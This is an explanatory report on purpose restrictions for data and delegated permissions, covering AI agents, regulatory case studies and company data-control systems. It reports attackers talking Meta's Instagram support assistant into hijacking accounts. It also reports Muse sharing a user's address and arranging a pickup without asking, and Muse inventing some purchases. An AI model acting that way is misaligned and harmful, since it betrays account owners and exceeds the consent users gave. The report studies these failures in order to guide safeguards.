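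The second agent may continue working after the first has changed its plan or the user has cancelled. Delegation can also multiply a permission. If a user allows one purchase and the assistant permits two helpers to buy one item each, both can obey their limits and still buy two items between them. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because neither helper has more authority than the assistant had. The system needs a shared record in which a helper reserves the purchase before making it.

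A delayed action can take effect after the reason for it has gone. While an email to a client is queued, the client's contact might leave the company or the user might withdraw approval. A check made when the email was queued would miss these changes, so the system has to check again before sending. If it has already passed the email to an outside service, cancelling the agent's credential won't stop delivery unless that service can also cancel the request.

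Retries can also lead an agent to buy the same thing twice. If a purchase times out, the agent may not know whether it went through. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifier, so the shop recognises the duplicate. An agent might instead try another tool or split the order in two, and the shop would then treat it as a new purchase.

Once a short-lived certificate expires, the agent can't make new calls under it, but expiry doesn't cancel an email already in another company's queue. Zhu and Wang propose that a certificate should also expire when the agent has completed the permitted action or after a set number of turns in the conversation, though their prototype uses only time limits.

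Cached results are the hardest case for purpose binding. After the task, the assistant may still have the records in its memory or in a stored conversation, and withdrawing its database access prevents only further reads. If the user later asks for a list of clients who might pay more, the assistant could answer from the stored copy without a call that the gateway would check. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate supports a decision about one action and doesn't prove that later uses of the returned data respect a privacy purpose. Controlling those uses requires either attaching labels that stay with the stored copy or deleting the copy when the task ends.

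## Case reports: data and permissions put to a second use

Case reports can show that purpose restrictions fail, and how. Nobody can count how often they fail outside controlled tests, because a case becomes known only when somebody notices a second use and makes it public.

### Twitter's security phone numbers

Between May 2013 and September 2019, Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses from more than 140 million users for account security, according to *Twitter to pay $150 million to settle allegations of data misuse*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. Twitter could text a login code to the number or use the number to help someone who had lost a password.

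Twitter's advertising system could also read the phone numbers that users had given for security. Advertisers uploaded their customers' contact details, and Twitter matched them against its own records to find those people's accounts. Someone who had given Twitter a number only for login codes could then see advertisements from a shop that had the same number.

Users were unlikely to notice, because these advertisements looked like any others. According to Silicon UK's *Twitter Fined $150 Million For Sharing User Telephone Numbers*, Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019, after it had stopped, and called the misuse unintentional. Outsiders could have found it by experiment, as researchers at Northeastern University and Princeton did with a similar practice at Facebook in 2018. They gave Facebook a phone number only for secure login and showed that advertisers could later use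 it to target the account.

In May 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement that required Twitter to pay $150 million and barred it from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively. Twitter also agreed to tell users about the misuse, according to The Record's *Twitter apologizes for abusing user security information after $150 million FTC settlement*. Another term required Twitter to offer secure login methods that don't need a phone number, which may be the most useful term because Twitter can't misuse a number it never receives. The penalty equaled about 18 days of Twitter's 2019 advertising revenue, which seems small for a practice that lasted over six years.

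The FTC could demand the money only because a 2011 order already forbade Twitter to misrepresent its privacy practices. The agency can't fine a company for a first violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022).

### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones with the app exchanged coded signals over Bluetooth and kept a record of these encounters. When users tested positive, they uploaded their records, and the health ministry decoded them to identify the contacts. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing.

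But the police could already demand data for criminal investigations under Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, which made no exception for the app. They used this power in a murder investigation in 2020, apparently without learning anything useful.

The public found out in January 2021, when a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data and a minister confirmed that they could. By then, nearly four in five residents were using the app or an equivalent wearable token. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the system, told Parliament that he had not had the Code in mind when he promised that the data was purely for contact tracing. This explanation is plausible, but it means the promise had been wrong from the start. The Code was older than the system and already allowed the second use, so nobody had to change the system.

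In February 2021, Parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime and set penalties of up to two years in prison for misuse. Nobody was punished for the earlier search, which had been lawful. The new law protected people much better than the Code had, but it permanently allowed some of the police use that the original promise had excluded. When Singapore shut the system down in 2023, it deleted the data except for the records from the murder case.

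### Everalbum's photo library

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. The app could group photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, Everalbum switched this feature on automatically for mobile users outside three US states and the European Union, and these users could not turn it off.

Both uses drew on the same photo library. The lawyers Millar and Marshall write that between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum allegedly combined users' pictures with millions of photos from public sources to develop face recognition. It used the results in its own app and also sold face recognition services to businesses. The company marketed these services first as Ever AI and later as Paravision, according to the Harvard law publication JOLT Digest.

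NBC News revealed the connection in May 2019. Ever AI had been openly advertising its technology on a website for corporate customers, but people storing holiday pictures in the app had no reason to look there.

Everalbum settled with the FTC in January 2021, and the order became final in May. The company paid no fine, but it had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, which it had promised to do but hadn't. It also had to delete face data from users who had not consented, along with the models it had developed from their photos. Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* notes that the company now needs people's consent for every use of biometric information, including developing models.

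The order may have changed little in practice. The app had already closed, and Paravision said that since September 2020 it had been selling a newer model built without Ever users' data.

### Facebook's developer access

Facebook let outside developers read some user data so their apps could offer personal features, such as showing which friends were playing a game. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this access for a personality quiz that he presented as research.

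The permission covered both the people who took the quiz and their friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million could have been affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used it to profile American voters. Facebook's rules forbade this, but its servers could check only whether the app had permission to read the data.

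*The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using the data. Facebook told the recipients to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. In March 2018, *The Observer* and *The New York Times*, with help from former Cambridge Analytica employee Christopher Wylie, reported that copies still existed.

The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for this and other breaches of a 2012 order. A new order required Facebook to review the privacy risks of new products and submit to an independent assessor. It also banned Facebook from using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising, which the 2018 experiment had exposed.

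Facebook had narrowed the permission long before then. It announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to most data about users' friends, but gave existing apps about a year to adapt. Kogan collected much of his data during that year. Applying the narrower permission to every app at once would probably have prevented most of the harm.

### Orders to delete a model

If a regulator orders a company to delete only the data it misused, the company can keep most of what it gained. A face recognition model still works after its developer erases the training photos. The Everalbum order therefore covered the photos, the "face embeddings" (lists of numbers that describe a face) and the models.

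Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". According to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Chopra contrasted the order with earlier cases in which the Commission had let violators keep algorithms that got much of their value from improperly obtained data.

Everalbum was not quite the first such case. In 2019, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, agreed to destroy the Facebook data and any work derived from it, including algorithms. After Everalbum, the FTC obtained similar terms from these companies, among others:

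| Year | Company | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Collected children's data through a diet app without parents' consent |
| 2023 | Edmodo | Collected pupils' data without valid consent and used it for advertising |
| 2023 | Ring | Let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves |
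| 2024 | Avast | Sold browsing data that it had collected through security software |

The total comes to roughly ten cases by the end of 2024 if we include orders against location data brokers, which covered products derived from the data. The exact number depends on what counts as a model. Even twice that number by 2026 would be tiny compared with the number of companies that train models on customers' data. Several of these cases also weren't about purpose. Rite Aid's main fault, for instance, was that its system made harmful mistakes.

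Regulators can't easily verify that a company has complied. Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in sworn statements, but these don't prove that no copy survives on a backup or a former employee's laptop. Facebook had already relied on written assurances in the Cambridge Analytica case, and they turned out to be worthless. Sworn statements to a regulator are probably more reliable because lying in them carries heavier penalties, but they still come from the party that broke the rule.

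It is also unclear what counts as derived from the data. Suppose a company uses a forbidden model to label a million new photos, trains another model on those labels and then deletes the first. The second model never processed a user's picture, but its training labels came from a model that did. An order can cover such models, but an inspector would have to rely on the company's own records of how it trained each one. Customers may also have copies of the first model, and the company keeps whatever it learned about building one.

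Deletion is also much easier to justify for a specialised model than for a general one. Users' photos were central to Everalbum's product. If a company had trained a large language model on billions of pages and a few thousand misused support tickets, a court might well find it disproportionate to delete the whole model. Removing only the tickets' influence is technically difficult. Deletion orders may therefore be weakest against the models that combine data from the most sources.

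### Instagram's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for its apps. Its stated purposes included preventing account takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*.

The assistant could change the contact details on Instagram accounts to help people who had lost access to theirs. Attackers persuaded it to do this for accounts they didn't own and then reset the passwords. The assistant was a confused deputy, because it acted for strangers with authority it had been given to help account owners.

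Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that attackers had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The attackers also claimed to have taken short account names with an alleged combined resale value of more than $500,000. Instructions for exploiting the weakness had begun to spread on Telegram the day before. But people there had been discussing it since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. If that is right, the attackers had about two months before the problem became widely known.

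Meta said it had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. Public attention led to a fix within days, and no court or regulator had to intervene, but Engadget noted that it was unclear how many accounts attackers had taken before then.

The attackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The second proof seems to have stopped them because the assistant could not waive it, however persuasive the attacker was. Paganini, in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, argues that an assistant with authority over account ownership becomes part of the security system.

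### Muse and the keyboard buyer

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", which is a very broad purpose. Later that month, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, asked Muse to handle enquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace.

Robb gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which drew partly on *The Guardian*'s review of the messages. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit, but it agreed on a price, gave a buyer the address and arranged a pickup while he was out.

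Robb learned of this from Muse late that evening. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot in which Muse reported that the buyer had arrived at about 9:15pm and left at 9:38pm. In between, Muse had sent the buyer an automatic reply saying that Robb was there.

It was unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, as Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Meta's David Singleton initially said that in similar reports Muse had followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was outside. He later went through the activity with Meta and learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton then said Meta had found "no breach of privacy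 controls".

Both of them could be right. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Checking each action separately is sensible, but if the rule is "allow all Marketplace messages", a message with a home address passes just as one about the keyboard's colour does. This is also the least clear second use of the six, because Robb had supplied the address for pickups. He disagreed with Muse about who would decide when a pickup took place.

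Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. That should help some people, but after two dozen routine approvals many would probably still choose "Allow Always". A separate permission for sharing an address would protect them even if they didn't read the prompt closely.

Muse had a similar problem with phone notifications. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees. One employee's Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but the notification displays the decrypted text. One permission can therefore expose messages from many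 apps, regardless of what the user has agreed with each app.

Another employee received bank balances that weren't his. It's unclear from the posts whether these belonged to another user or Muse had made them up, as it had with some purchases. A group of US states led by Montana is now investigating Muse, according to *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) on the technology blog MadRobot.

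### Who discovered the second use

| Case | Who revealed it | Time before it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | The company | Over six years |
| TraceTogether | A minister, answering a question in Parliament | Up to eight months after the police search |
| Everalbum | Journalists | About 20 months |
| Cambridge Analytica | Journalists, later with a former employee | More than a year, and nearly four for the surviving copies |
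| Instagram | Attackers and journalists | Probably about two months |
| Muse | The agent told the user | A few hours |

The two agent cases came to light fastest, mainly because people notice when they lose an account or when a stranger comes to their door. Twitter and Everalbum reused data inside their own systems, where users couldn't see it, and the practices lasted for years.

The record therefore tends to miss second uses that outsiders can't see. If Twitter had used the phone numbers only to train an internal model of which users were likely to leave, researchers would have had no advertising lists to test, and perhaps nobody would ever have reported it. The table can't include second uses that are still undiscovered, so the true durations are probably longer than these six suggest. The two agent cases also don't show that agents usually get caught quickly, since a user would see little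 sign of an agent silently reading unnecessary messages.

### What the sanctions changed

Sanctions came late. Twitter settled more than two and a half years after it had stopped using the numbers, and the FTC fined Facebook about five years after Kogan collected the data. The large penalties also depended on earlier orders, so Everalbum, which was under no earlier order, paid nothing. An FTC order is partly a warning that the next violation will be expensive, but it didn't deter Twitter or Facebook, which were both under one when they broke the rules.

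The Everalbum case may have deterred other companies. If a company's lawyers read about it and stopped a plan to train on customers' photos, nobody would write a case report. The cases therefore can't show how well sanctions prevent misuse overall, but they do show that a fine doesn't return the data. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, making the same point about withdrawing an agent's access. He said there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

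The more lasting changes came when a sanction or repair altered the data pipeline itself, so that protection did not depend on the data holder keeping its promise. Twitter must now let people secure an account without a phone number, and TraceTogether's data has been deleted except for what is in one case file.

### Whether a narrower channel would have been enough

A narrower channel would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm in four of the six cases. Facebook could have withheld friends' data from the quiz, and Twitter could have offered login codes from an app. Muse could have needed separate permission to share an address. Singapore could have used the system that Apple and Google offered from May 2020, in which phones compare random codes among themselves. The health ministry would then have had no central record of who met whom, and the police could have learned far less. Tracing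 would have been slower, though, because officials could not have called contacts directly.

Everalbum's case is different because an app that organises photos by face needs to process them. The app could have done this on each user's phone. Once the photos were on Everalbum's servers, only a check at the time of use could have kept them out of the training data, by stopping the training job from reading any photo whose owner hadn't agreed to that use. Everalbum would have had to build and run that check against its own commercial interest.

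The Instagram assistant also needed its broad power to link new email addresses, because someone who has lost access to an old address can recover an account only if Meta links a new one. Meta could have kept that power but required a check outside the language model, such as confirmation through a phone or another contact already on the account. That would have stopped most of these attackers, but it would also have locked out some real owners who had lost access to all their contact methods at once. Those owners would still need a slower procedure with a human reviewer, and attackers can deceive reviewers too.

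## Engineering reports: purpose restrictions inside company data systems

Meta and LinkedIn have published detailed accounts of internal checks like the one Everalbum lacked. Nearly all the evidence on how well these checks work comes from the two companies. The main outside evidence, court testimony and official assessments, concerns only Meta.

### Hippocratic databases

An early design came from IBM. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, named it after the doctors' oath and argued that privacy protection should be part of the database itself. Their example is an online bookseller. Alice lets it use her data only to complete her purchase, while Bob also accepts registration and book recommendations. The database stores these choices with each record (the books here are invented):

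| Customer | Book | Allowed purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Gardening guide | Purchase |
| Bob | Crime novel | Purchase, registration, recommendations |

As in Byun and colleagues' later model, every query states its purpose. Suppose an analyst wants data for recommendations and asks for all orders:

```
SELECT customer, book FROM orders
```

The database hides any record that doesn't allow this purpose, as if the analyst had written:

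```
SELECT customer, book FROM orders
WHERE allowed_purposes CONTAINS 'recommendations'
```

The result contains Bob's novel and leaves out Alice's guide.

Before the query runs, the database also checks whether the employee may read the requested columns for the stated purpose, so a customer service worker can see email addresses but not card numbers. After the query runs, the database compares the result with the employee's usual behaviour. It would raise an alarm if someone who normally reads fewer than 1,000 records a day suddenly requested every customer's address. This partly makes up for letting employees declare their own purposes.

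The design remained mostly a research idea. Agrawal and colleagues called it a "strawman" and listed problems they hadn't solved, such as the overhead of checking every record and the difficulty of deleting data from logs and backups. Purposes stored once per record were also too coarse to record some choices. For example, Bob might accept sales calls at home but not at work.

LinkedIn's engineers give other reasons why early designs didn't suit large companies. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Byun and colleagues' related system could hide only whole rows, and that a company had to rewrite its stored data whenever purposes changed. If the bookseller added a purpose, for example, it would have to update the records of every customer who agreed to it. Large companies also run several programs on the same data, so a check built into one database program doesn't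 cover the others.

Some commercial products implement parts of purpose binding. Immuta's *Data policies*, for example, describes rules that mask data unless the user is acting under a purpose allowed for that data.

### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta used to enforce purpose restrictions with conditions in its code and lists of who could open each dataset. Engineers had to keep auditing these checks as the code changed, and had to store data for different purposes separately (Meta, 2024). Meta replaced this approach with Policy Zones, an information-flow control system whose labels follow the data through Meta's programs.

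Meta illustrates this with a rule that lets programs use banana data for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. An engineer introduces the rule in four steps:

1. Find the datasets that contain banana data and label them. A machine-learning classifier helps with the search.
2. Trace where the data goes, using data lineage, a map of which datasets and programs feed which others.
3. Deal with every flow that breaks the rule. If the use is allowed, the engineer labels the destination. If not, the engineer blocks the flow. If no banana data actually reaches the destination, the engineer marks the flow as reclassified, which exempts it.
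4. Switch from logging to enforcement. In logging mode, the system records violations but lets them happen. In enforcement mode, it stops them.

Suppose a web request reads the banana database and writes to two logs. The engineer labels one log and removes the banana data from the other. If a colleague later adds a third log without a label, writes to it fail.

Starting in logging mode makes sense because blocking immediately could break products in use. But the rule doesn't stop any violations until it switches to blocking mode. That could take a long time, since some rules have required work from hundreds or thousands of engineers.

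Meta (2025) describes how the system checks queries in its data warehouse, the central store it uses for analysis and AI training. Take a daily job that counts how many messages each user sent:

1. A parser works out which tables the query reads and writes.
2. A policy service checks that the purpose is allowed and that the output table has the same labels as the inputs.
3. If so, the service issues a cryptographically signed key.
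4. The job presents the key when it reads the data, and a second service checks it before granting access.

That second service used to receive only requests such as "read table A by identity X". It now also receives information about whether the read belongs to an approved flow, which ordinary access control doesn't use.

According to Meta, Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, and performs trillions of user consent checks an hour. These figures show that the system is heavily used, but they don't measure its accuracy. Meta doesn't report how many forbidden flows the system has blocked or missed, or what share of the company's personal data is correctly labelled.

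### Labels that spread too far

In Meta's Policy Zones, a table inherits a label even if the query that produced it used the labelled data only incidentally. Meta calls this label creep, and it is a usual problem with strict labels. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists it among the main design challenges, along with managing reclassification, Meta's version of declassification.

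Meta first tried to handle exceptions with detailed rules, but engineers found it hard to understand why the system had blocked their work. It then switched to simple labels and handled difficult cases through reclassification. An expert might approve a reclassification after a review, or a program might add enough statistical noise to hide individuals. This made the rules easier to follow but made more depend on the exceptions.

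The parser also misses some code. Engineers can process small datasets in a general-purpose programming language, where it is harder to work out which input affected which output. In 2025, Meta still handled some of these cases by storing data separately, the method Policy Zones was supposed to replace.

*A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (2026) notes that information-flow control can't distinguish flows by purpose. Meta's engineers therefore also have to supply the purpose of each job.

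### LinkedIn's Data Guard

LinkedIn's system gives each program only the profile data that members have allowed for that program's purpose. Members can decide separately whether LinkedIn may use their education or employer for advertising and for job recommendations. Suppose a member allows LinkedIn to use only her employer for advertising and only her education for job recommendations. A program that reads her profile for advertising gets her employer and a blank education field, while one that reads it for job recommendations gets her education and a blank employer field.

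Data Guard does this with views, stored queries that programs can read as if they were tables. It creates a view for each combination of table and purpose that needs one, then redirects each job to the right view. Each view has the same columns as the original table, so developers don't have to change their code. The system can also blank out a single item in a list, so a company doesn't have to withhold a whole column because of one sensitive entry.

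Looking up the choices of more than a billion members for every query would be slow. LinkedIn therefore stores each setting as a compressed list of the members who chose the less common answer. A list of 200 million members takes up about 134 megabytes, small enough for each machine to keep in memory.

Tran and colleagues report that Data Guard enforces more than 110 policies for over 50 purposes. It protects more than 4,000 tables and 20,000 table accesses a day. In case studies of some critical applications, it increased processor use by 13.2% on average, which is a noticeable amount of extra computing in a warehouse of LinkedIn's size. They write that organisations like theirs commonly have tens or hundreds of thousands of datasets. The protected tables may therefore be a small part of the total, though many of the others may contain no personal data.

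The three designs depend on people in different ways:

| | Hippocratic database | Policy Zones | Data Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the purpose | The employee states it in the query | Engineers assign it to the job or type of model | The company assigns it to the account that runs the job |
| Response to a forbidden use | Hides the record or refuses the query | Blocks the flow, once enforcement is on | Blanks out the value or removes the row |
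| Data copied to a new table | Not a focus of the design | The label has to follow | Whoever produces the table labels it |

Tying the purpose to an account makes casual lying harder, since an analyst can't simply type in a different purpose. But if someone runs an advertising job from the recommendations account, Data Guard will give it the wrong view. LinkedIn monitors its logs for attempts to bypass the system, but this job would look normal there unless somebody examined what it did with the data.

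### Lineage beyond one company

Other companies can record lineage with OpenLineage, an open standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each program reports when it runs, which datasets it reads and which it writes. The resulting record shows how datasets are connected but doesn't block anything. It helps control access only when access software uses it to copy restrictions from a source to everything derived from it. *Data Flow Control* (2026) finds that existing systems for tracking data in databases are designed for audits after the event, and proposes enforcing such restrictions while a query runs.

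AI agents make data lineage harder to follow. An agent might query a database, process the result in Python, save a file and paste part of it into a prompt. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that tools outside the database can track bytes moving between files and processes, but not the information in them. If the agent summarises a tax record in its own words, these tools cannot recognise the summary as tax data. The paper suggests placing checks where the agent calls a tool, builds a prompt, updates its memory or writes a file.

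### What outsiders found at Meta

In a leaked 2021 document, some of Facebook's privacy engineers wrote that the company didn't have enough control over its systems to promise "we will not use X data for Y purpose", according to The Intercept (2022). Vice's *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* quotes their comparison of user data to ink poured into a lake. Facebook replied that it was wrong to conclude from the document that the company couldn't comply with privacy rules, according to IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data*.

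In March 2022, in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a court-appointed expert asked two Facebook engineers what personal data about 55 internal systems held. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could answer. He added that Facebook rarely documented which data flowed through its systems, and that the code often served as its own documentation. Meta told The Intercept it was unsurprising that one engineer didn't know where all user data was.

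That reply is partly reasonable, since a company can know things that no single employee does. Facebook also had an interest in making the search sound difficult, because the plaintiffs wanted it to hand over everything it held about them. But Facebook also struggled to answer as a company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022) records that Facebook was told to list and describe the relevant systems, and first supplied a list without descriptions. A classification tool later found about 11,000 warehouse tables that might contain the plaintiffs' data. The expert ordered a search of 500, with each side choosing half, so more than 95% of the tables were left out of the sample.

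This evidence predates Meta's reports on Policy Zones by two years or more, and the company may have much better control now. Its lineage system is meant to answer the questions that Zarashaw couldn't, but there is no comparable testimony on whether it does.

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC imposed a 20-year order under which an assessor reports regularly on Meta's privacy programme, as Protti (2021) explained for the company in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*. The first report, by the consulting firm Protiviti, found both progress and substantial gaps. The public can learn little more from it. In the copy that Swift (2021) obtained for *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the FTC had blacked out the explanation of the gaps and even the number of documents that Protiviti had reviewed. Meta said the redactions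 protected confidential commercial information.

In one legible passage about purpose, Protiviti wrote that Facebook had new procedures to stop phone numbers given for secure login from being used for advertising. The published text doesn't show how Protiviti tested whether the procedures worked.

The regulator can read the full report and act on it. The FTC (2023) said the assessor's findings pointed to substantial risks to the public. It proposed barring Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. It also proposed stricter rules on Meta's data inventory. Meta challenged the proceedings in court, and the two sides were still arguing in April 2026 over whether the FTC could reopen the order (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026).

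### Labels on training data

Policy Zones also covers AI training. When a training job reads labelled data, the job takes on the label and passes it to the finished model. Meta's example is a spam filter trained on information about messages, such as delivery times, but not on their content. The filter inherits the label for messaging data, so other teams can't freely reuse it for another purpose.

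Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes extending purpose restrictions to data from the company's AI glasses. Data lineage tracks users' requests from the glasses into warehouse tables, then into training jobs and the saved versions of the models those jobs produce. A job that uses this protected data can start only if the rules allow every dataset it reads to be used for the job's purpose.

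However, the check enforces Meta's own list of permitted purposes. In November 2025, Meta updated *Privacy Matters* (2023) to clarify that it may train its AI on messages people choose to share with its AI features. If someone shares a friend's message to get help with a reply, a training job could therefore use that message without breaking Meta's rules, even though the friend did not choose to share it with the AI.

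### Why training breaks the chain

A label can follow a model as a whole, but it can't follow one item through training. In a simple form of training, each step adjusts the parameters like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(xₜ, θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the parameters at step t, xₜ is the next batch of examples, and η sets the size of the step. The function g gives the direction in which the model's error on those examples would grow fastest, so each step moves the parameters the opposite way. A support ticket used at step 10 may change millions of parameters slightly. Every later step starts from those changed values, so the effects of the ticket and of all later examples become mixed, and the ticket's label can't be attached to any particular parameter.

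The cautious solution is to use the model only for purposes that all its sources allow. Suppose one dataset may be used for spam filtering and recommendations, and another for spam filtering and advertising. A model trained on both may be used only for spam filtering. This works for specialised models, but a general model with hundreds of restricted sources might have no permitted use left. Its developer would have to leave out data, obtain wider permission or grant an exception.

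### Removing data from a model

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data after training. Retraining from scratch without that data is certain to work, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced this computation by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. To remove an item, they retrained only the model that had used it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for pictures of house numbers, but only 1.36 times as fast for a harder image task. Dividing the data would probably harm a large language model more, since each part would learn from much less text.

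Methods that require less computing adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, but the information may still be there. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models after reducing the numerical precision of their parameters, a common way to save memory. Among methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal before this change and 83% after it. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often reversed it. Newer methods may do better, but a regulator shouldn't accept a model's failure to produce information as proof that the information was removed. The CMA didn't require Google to remove content it had already added to its search models.

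Unlearning also doesn't fit every purpose rule. If a customer allows a company to use a ticket for fraud detection but not for a chatbot, deleting the ticket's influence from a model that does both would also end the permitted use.

Separate models avoid this, but a company has to train and run more models. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, offers a compromise in which each data owner trains a separate module alongside a shared public model, and an operator can include or leave out modules for each use. Across 31 tasks, adding the modules improved on the public model by 41% on average. Leaving out a module removes its owner's data completely, because no other module learned from it. But an operator can only include or leave out an owner's whole dataset, so a newspaper couldn't withdraw a single article without retraining its module.

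### What an outsider could verify

Audit logs are the most obvious evidence, and both companies already keep them. The signed keys in Meta's warehouse could help an auditor confirm that the policy service approved a given read, but the auditor couldn't use them to find a copy that left through a program the system doesn't cover. The auditor would also have to check a sample of the labels and reclassifications against the data, because even a perfect log is weak evidence if the tables are labelled wrongly.

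Agrawal and colleagues suggested a test that doesn't rely on the company's records. An outside organisation would add invented customers to a database, each with a unique, working email address. If an advertisement arrived at one of these addresses, the organisation would know that somebody had misused or stolen the data. Anyone can do something similar by giving each shop a different email address. The method only detects misuse that leads to a message, so it would miss an internal training job that used the data.

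Attested computing could cover some internal uses. A special processor calculates a short code from the program it has loaded and signs that code with a key built into the chip. An outsider who has inspected the program can then confirm that this exact version is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses this method for AI requests. An Apple device sends data only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has made available for inspection.

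For the news site, Google could run a training program in this way and let an inspector confirm that the program skips pages whose publishers have refused. But this would prove only what that program did. Google also holds the pages for search and could read them with another program on an ordinary machine. To rule that out, Google would have to encrypt the stored pages and release the key only to programs the inspector had approved. The inspector would then have to examine every such program, including the search engine, and repeat the work whenever Google changed one of them.
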